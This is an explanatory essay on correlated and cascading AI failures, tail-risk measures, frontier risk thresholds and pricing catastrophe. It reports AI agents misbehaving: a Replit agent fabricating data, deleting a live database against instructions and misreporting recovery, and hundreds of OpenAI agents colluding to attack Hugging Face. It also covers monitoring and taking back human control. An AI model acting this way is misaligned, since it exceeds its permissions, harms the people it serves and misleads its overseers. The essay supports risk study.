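Robodebt repeated a single mistake, income averaging, for hundreds of thousands of people. An official who misread the rules would have harmed only the people whose cases they handled. AI systems are prone to widespread failures like Robodebt's because thousands of organisations may use the same model, and one bad update can reach all of them.

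In what engineers call a *common-cause failure*, one shared fault produces many errors at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

An average error rate doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose a company uses an AI system at 1,000 sites, and each site has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million.

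| | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk is shared | All sites fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $19 million | $116 million | $1 billion |

The expected loss is the same in every column because an average doesn't depend on whether failures happen together. If all the sites fail together, the company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. In the middle column, each site has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others. Even that small shared risk makes the worst years six times as costly.

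A clean record is also much weaker evidence when failures have a common cause. If all the sites fail together, the company has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without a failure. It would then have 20,000 site-years of clean data but only 20 independent cases, one for each year. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so the yearly failure rate could be as high as 15%. Counting every site-year as a separate case would wrongly put the rate below 0.015%.

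Shared faults weaken backups too. Suppose two programs each miss 1% of tumours. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one tumour in 10,000. If a tenth of each program's misses come from a shared fault, such as the same gap in their training data, both will miss about one in 925. A hospital that uses one AI model to check another therefore needs to know how often the two make the same mistake.

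The cheapest protection is to release updates in stages. If the company sends each update to ten sites a week before the rest, a fault that shows up immediately costs $10 million instead of $1 billion. Staging doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a later event, such as a particular date, triggers it everywhere.

### Paying to avoid the worst years

The company could also use several different systems, which is more expensive. In this invented example, it chooses between one system for all 1,000 sites and ten systems for 100 sites each. Each system has a 1% chance per year of failing at all its sites, and the ten fail independently.

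| | One system | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly savings before failures | $30 million | $25 million |
| Expected loss from failures | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Expected net benefit** | **$20 million** | **$15 million** |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $1 billion | $144 million |
| Yearly chance of losing $500 million or more | 1% | About 1 in 40 million |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the single system by $5 million a year. Three common ways of taking the worst years into account can each reverse that result.

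The company can give large losses extra weight. Suppose it counts every dollar lost beyond the first $500 million as *w* dollars. The net benefit of the single system, in millions, is then

30 − 0.01 × (500 + 500*w*) = 25 − 5*w*,

so the ten systems are better if *w* is above 2. Economists call this kind of preference *risk aversion*, and the usual justification is that money matters more to people who have less of it. A company that has lost $500 million may go bankrupt if it loses another $500 million, and the people it harmed may then get nothing. A simultaneous failure may also cost more per site because there aren't enough engineers or spare staff to go round. That isn't a matter of attitude to risk, and the company should include it in the expected loss.

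Giving extra weight to deaths that happen together is harder to justify, since the thousandth person to die loses as much as the first. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that such a weight conflicts with spreading risk fairly. Suppose an employer must choose between a job that will certainly kill one particular worker and a job that gives each of two workers an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Most people would choose to share the risk, but that creates a 25% chance that both workers die. Someone who gives extra weight to multiple deaths therefore has a reason to choose the certain death instead. Extra weight is easier to justify when a disaster would kill so many people that it also destroyed the hospitals, families and institutions on which the survivors depend.

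Instead of weighting every outcome, the company can look only at the worst ones. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1% of years. The company could subtract a share λ of it from the expected benefit:

score = expected net benefit − λ × CVaR.

The ten systems score higher if λ is above about 0.006, which means the company would give up more than about 0.6 cents of expected benefit to reduce the average loss in its worst years by a dollar. International banking standards adopted a similar average for trading losses in 2016. The older measure was the loss that a bank would exceed only 1% of the time, which did not reflect how much larger the loss could be.

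CVaR depends on rare events, for which data are scarcest. It can also understate the risk of losses much rarer than the cut-off. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion adds at most $10 million to the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so a company that used CVaR alone might decide the risk was small.

The third method is to cap the probability of disaster. If the company refuses any arrangement with more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $500 million, it must reject the single system whatever the savings. A cap suits an organisation that could not recover from such a loss. Its drawback is that it excludes a system just above the limit and allows one just below it, however much benefit is lost.

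All three methods cost this company $5 million a year in expected benefit, or $500 million over a century. In exchange, the company avoids a single loss of $1 billion, but it will have more frequent losses of $100 million that add up to the same amount on average. The protection also depends on the ten systems being different. If they all rely on the same underlying AI model, the company may still have a single point of failure.

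### Ruin

Some losses end the activity for good. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis fails for this kind of *ruin*:

1. Destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm.
2. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite.
3. The benefits are finite.
4. So no benefit can justify any risk of ruin.

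This argument has the same weakness as the claim that life has infinite value. Refusing a technology can also carry some risk of ruin, for example if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the argument gives no way to choose between them. It also doesn't support a cap on risk, because it rules out even the small risk that a cap would allow.

A better reason for a cap is that repeated small risks build up. If the yearly probability of ruin is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a century, that chance is 37% if *p* is 1%, and 99% if *p* is 1 in 10,000. Someone who judges each year's gamble separately may accept every one and end up with a total risk they would never have agreed to.

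Physicists faced this question when some people worried that a particle collider on Long Island, the RHIC, might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* suggests that the yearly probability of such a catastrophe should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. With 8 billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ would mean an average of one death every 125,000 years. The paper concedes that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might find this limit too strict, since the experiments would probably advance basic science, but it adds that benefits can justify taking the risk without making it negligible.

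A limit on each person's risk is no substitute. A machine with a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would put each person exactly at Britain's limit for broadly acceptable risk, even though the expected death toll would be 8,000 a year.

### Errors that trigger more errors

Some errors lead to others even without a shared fault. An AI agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output can cause its next mistake. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit made up data, deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to leave it alone, and then wrongly reported that nobody could recover it.

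A *Hawkes process* is a standard mathematical model of such clusters. Each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

λ(*t*) = μ + the sum of φ(*t* − *tᵢ*) over all past incidents,

where μ is the rate of spontaneous incidents, *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier incident and φ is its remaining effect, which fades with time. Let *n* be the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers. Those can trigger others in turn, so each spontaneous incident leads to a total of

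1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 / (1 − *n*)

incidents, as long as *n* is below 1. The total is 2 if *n* is 0.5, and 10 if *n* is 0.9.

This makes early review more valuable. If the reviewer catches an error before it can trigger others, the review also prevents the later losses, and the break-even rate for spontaneous errors falls from *c*/(*rL*) to

*c*(1 − *n*) / (*rL*).

With *n* at 0.9, the system has to be ten times as accurate before it should act alone.

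Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that past incidents improved predictions of new ones in records of both coding agents and agents doing tasks with conflicting goals. The evidence is still thin, because the coding test contained only 52 incidents in 78 sessions and the researchers describe their labels as provisional. They also cite conflicting results on groups of agents. One study found that a single planted error could cause widespread failure, while another found that false claims faded as they passed from agent to agent.

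They then simulated a project that alternates between an AI acting alone and a more reliable but more expensive human working with AI help. A supervising program learns from the incidents when to switch. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the human permanently in charge. The time under human control depended heavily on how strongly incidents clustered and how much the human cost. The table gives the results for projects that start with the AI in charge.

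| Change from the baseline simulation | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| Half as much clustering | 0.9% |
| No change | 46.4% |
| One and a half times as much clustering | 73.6% |
| Human costs 25% less | 76.0% |
| Human costs 25% more | 13.7% |

An organisation shouldn't copy these percentages, since they come from invented costs and an assumed effect of checking. The simulated supervisor also learns of every incident immediately, whereas a hospital may not discover a missed tumour for a year. But the results suggest that a cluster of recent errors can justify taking back control even if the long-run error rate is still acceptable. The monthly counts described earlier could miss such a cluster, or reveal it only after it had ended.

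### Seven hundred agents

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal what they do together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work independently, but about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People at first believed one or two agents were responsible, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026), which cites METR's independent review.

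Suppose tests of single agents found that 1 in 1,000 did something it was not allowed to do (these figures are invented). A company running 20,000 agents would expect about 20 to break the rules. If the agents acted independently, it would almost never see more than 40, so it would have no reason to prepare for 700. Once agents can communicate, the company has to test them as a group and limit what the whole group can reach.

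In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This defect undermines most of the calculations for AI agents, because an agent's permissions are what limit the loss from an error. If a travel agent program can spend at most $500, a bad booking costs at most $500. If it sometimes exceeds its permissions, nobody can say what the largest loss might be, even if it has a high success rate at booking flights. A widely used model would also have the same defect in every organisation that used it. Withholding the model deprives users of whatever it would have done well, but OpenAI can still release a corrected version later.

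### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies and regulators also set limits for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit.

| Kind of threshold | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation used to train the model | Only loosely related to danger |
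| Capability | What the model can do, such as help someone make a weapon | Leaves out how likely anyone is to use it for harm |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Very hard to estimate |

They recommend using compute only to pick out models that need closer examination. A company should then choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would exceed it without further safeguards, and base most of its decisions on tests for those capabilities.

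Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that two groups a year will seriously attempt such an attack, and that full help from the model would raise each group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the added risk is about 2 × 0.05, or 10% a year, so the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of that help. If the company has underestimated the number of groups by a factor of ten, they have to stop 99.99%. These figures are invented, and a real company would have little better evidence for its own estimates, because no such attack has happened.

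Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A threshold chosen in advance still makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets the company compare different dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. But a company that wants to release its model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step towards an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result.

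The company must also decide what to compare its model with. If attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model, releasing its own adds little risk. But if every company reasons this way, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

Other industries offer no obvious limit to copy. The paper cites two limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while 1 in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times as strict. Some of the difference may come from what each limit covers, because a limit for one site should be stricter than a limit for a whole activity, just as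 the airliner limit for one type of failure is stricter than the limit for the whole aircraft.

Experts are also divided on how binding such limits should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the OECD and researchers in Oxford and elsewhere asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
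|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should follow the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

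The average response was 0.00 on whether a company should be strictly forbidden to release a model that exceeds a risk threshold. The survey is from autumn 2024, before agents were in wide use, and it had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Experts from private companies were less willing than other experts to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds.

### Published limits

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to state and justify in advance how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They may also use probability estimates, but the Code doesn't require them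 or set a maximum probability.

Companies' frameworks contain some numbers, though mostly of other kinds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches one of the framework's highest capability thresholds if it speeds up AI research fivefold for several months. xAI's framework of August 2025 requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on certain dangerous subjects. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports. Semafor reported that the company also dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

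None of these figures is a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives the size of the loss but not how often the company would accept it. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is a probability, but it applies to single requests. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made 20 requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

A company might reasonably refuse to publish a maximum acceptable risk because it can't estimate the risk well enough to know whether it has complied. But releasing a model still implies that the company considers the risk acceptable, just as a hospital's safety budget implies a price for a life. If the company published even a rough range, outsiders could challenge the estimate and the limit separately.

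### Pricing a catastrophe

Someone who wants to compare the risk of catastrophe with the benefits of AI could try using the VSL. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 340 million Americans. The expected loss is

340,000,000 / 10,000 = 34,000 deaths a year,

34,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $480 billion a year.

That is about 1.5% of what the American economy produces in a year, or $1,420 per person.

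Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use sums of this kind to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Some philosophers defend such spending by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think that this argument proves too much, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They therefore count only American deaths, priced in the usual way:

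1. A package of measures, from vaccine research to AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. This would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7%.
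5. So the benefits exceed the cost.

They choose cautious values for the VSL and the discount rate, and about 80% of the benefit goes to people who are already alive. The weak point is step 2, because nobody can test the figure of 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar that seems plausible to them. With their other figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the total risk over the decade, which they estimate at 1.85%, largely from the philosopher Toby Ord's judgements. If the true risk were only 0.05%, removing all of it would not be enough to break even.

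Judging the measures as a package also hides differences between them. Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion of the total. By the same method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A more expensive measure might pass the test only as part of the package.

Whether we value lives or years of life matters here, as it did for X-rays. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per QALY, the benefit would be about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, the figure used earlier for the hospital, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth. They argue that the $50,000 figure is out of date and has no principled basis.

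Critics object more fundamentally that the VSL describes only small, independent risks. The objection about size applies to a yearly risk of 1%, though not to a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is typical of wage studies. By the VSL, removing a yearly risk of 1% would be worth $142,000 per person and $48 trillion in total, more than the economy produces in a year, so the VSL isn't usable for a risk that large.

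The objection about independence is harder to answer. A roofer who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects his family and his town to survive him. Wage studies don't measure what he would pay to prevent an event that also killed his children and everyone he knew. The VSL treats 34,000 certain, separate deaths a year as exactly as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the entire population, although losing everyone would also rule out future generations. Most people would probably consider the second worse, and on that view $480 billion is too low.

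Other assumptions can lower the price. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines how the American judge Richard Posner priced human extinction to assess whether the RHIC collider was worth running. Posner used what people pay to avoid very improbable deaths, which gave $50,000 per life and $300 trillion for humanity. He then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. On his figures, the experiment had a net loss of $100 million. At $14.2 million per life, the same population would be worth 284 times as much, before any adjustment for future lives. *The Black Hole Case* calls the analysis fragile and questions why a price drawn from improbable deaths should measure what a human life is worth.

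The VSL can still be used to test whether a decision depends on the price put on a life. If correcting for publication bias reduced the VSL by 75%, the 1-in-10,000 risk would still cost about $120 billion a year. A model with benefits worth $5 billion a year would therefore fail a cost-benefit test at either VSL, and critics who think extinction is worse than the VSL implies would also reject it.

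If the model's benefits were worth $600 billion a year, they would exceed the expected loss by $120 billion at the full VSL. A government that capped the yearly risk at 1 in a million would still refuse the model and give up that net benefit. Before calling the cap wasteful, officials should consider how sure they are of the 1 in 10,000 estimate. If they think the true figure is just as likely to be 1 in 1,000, the average probability is 5.5 in 10,000 and the expected loss is about $2.7 trillion a year, so the model would fail even without a cap.
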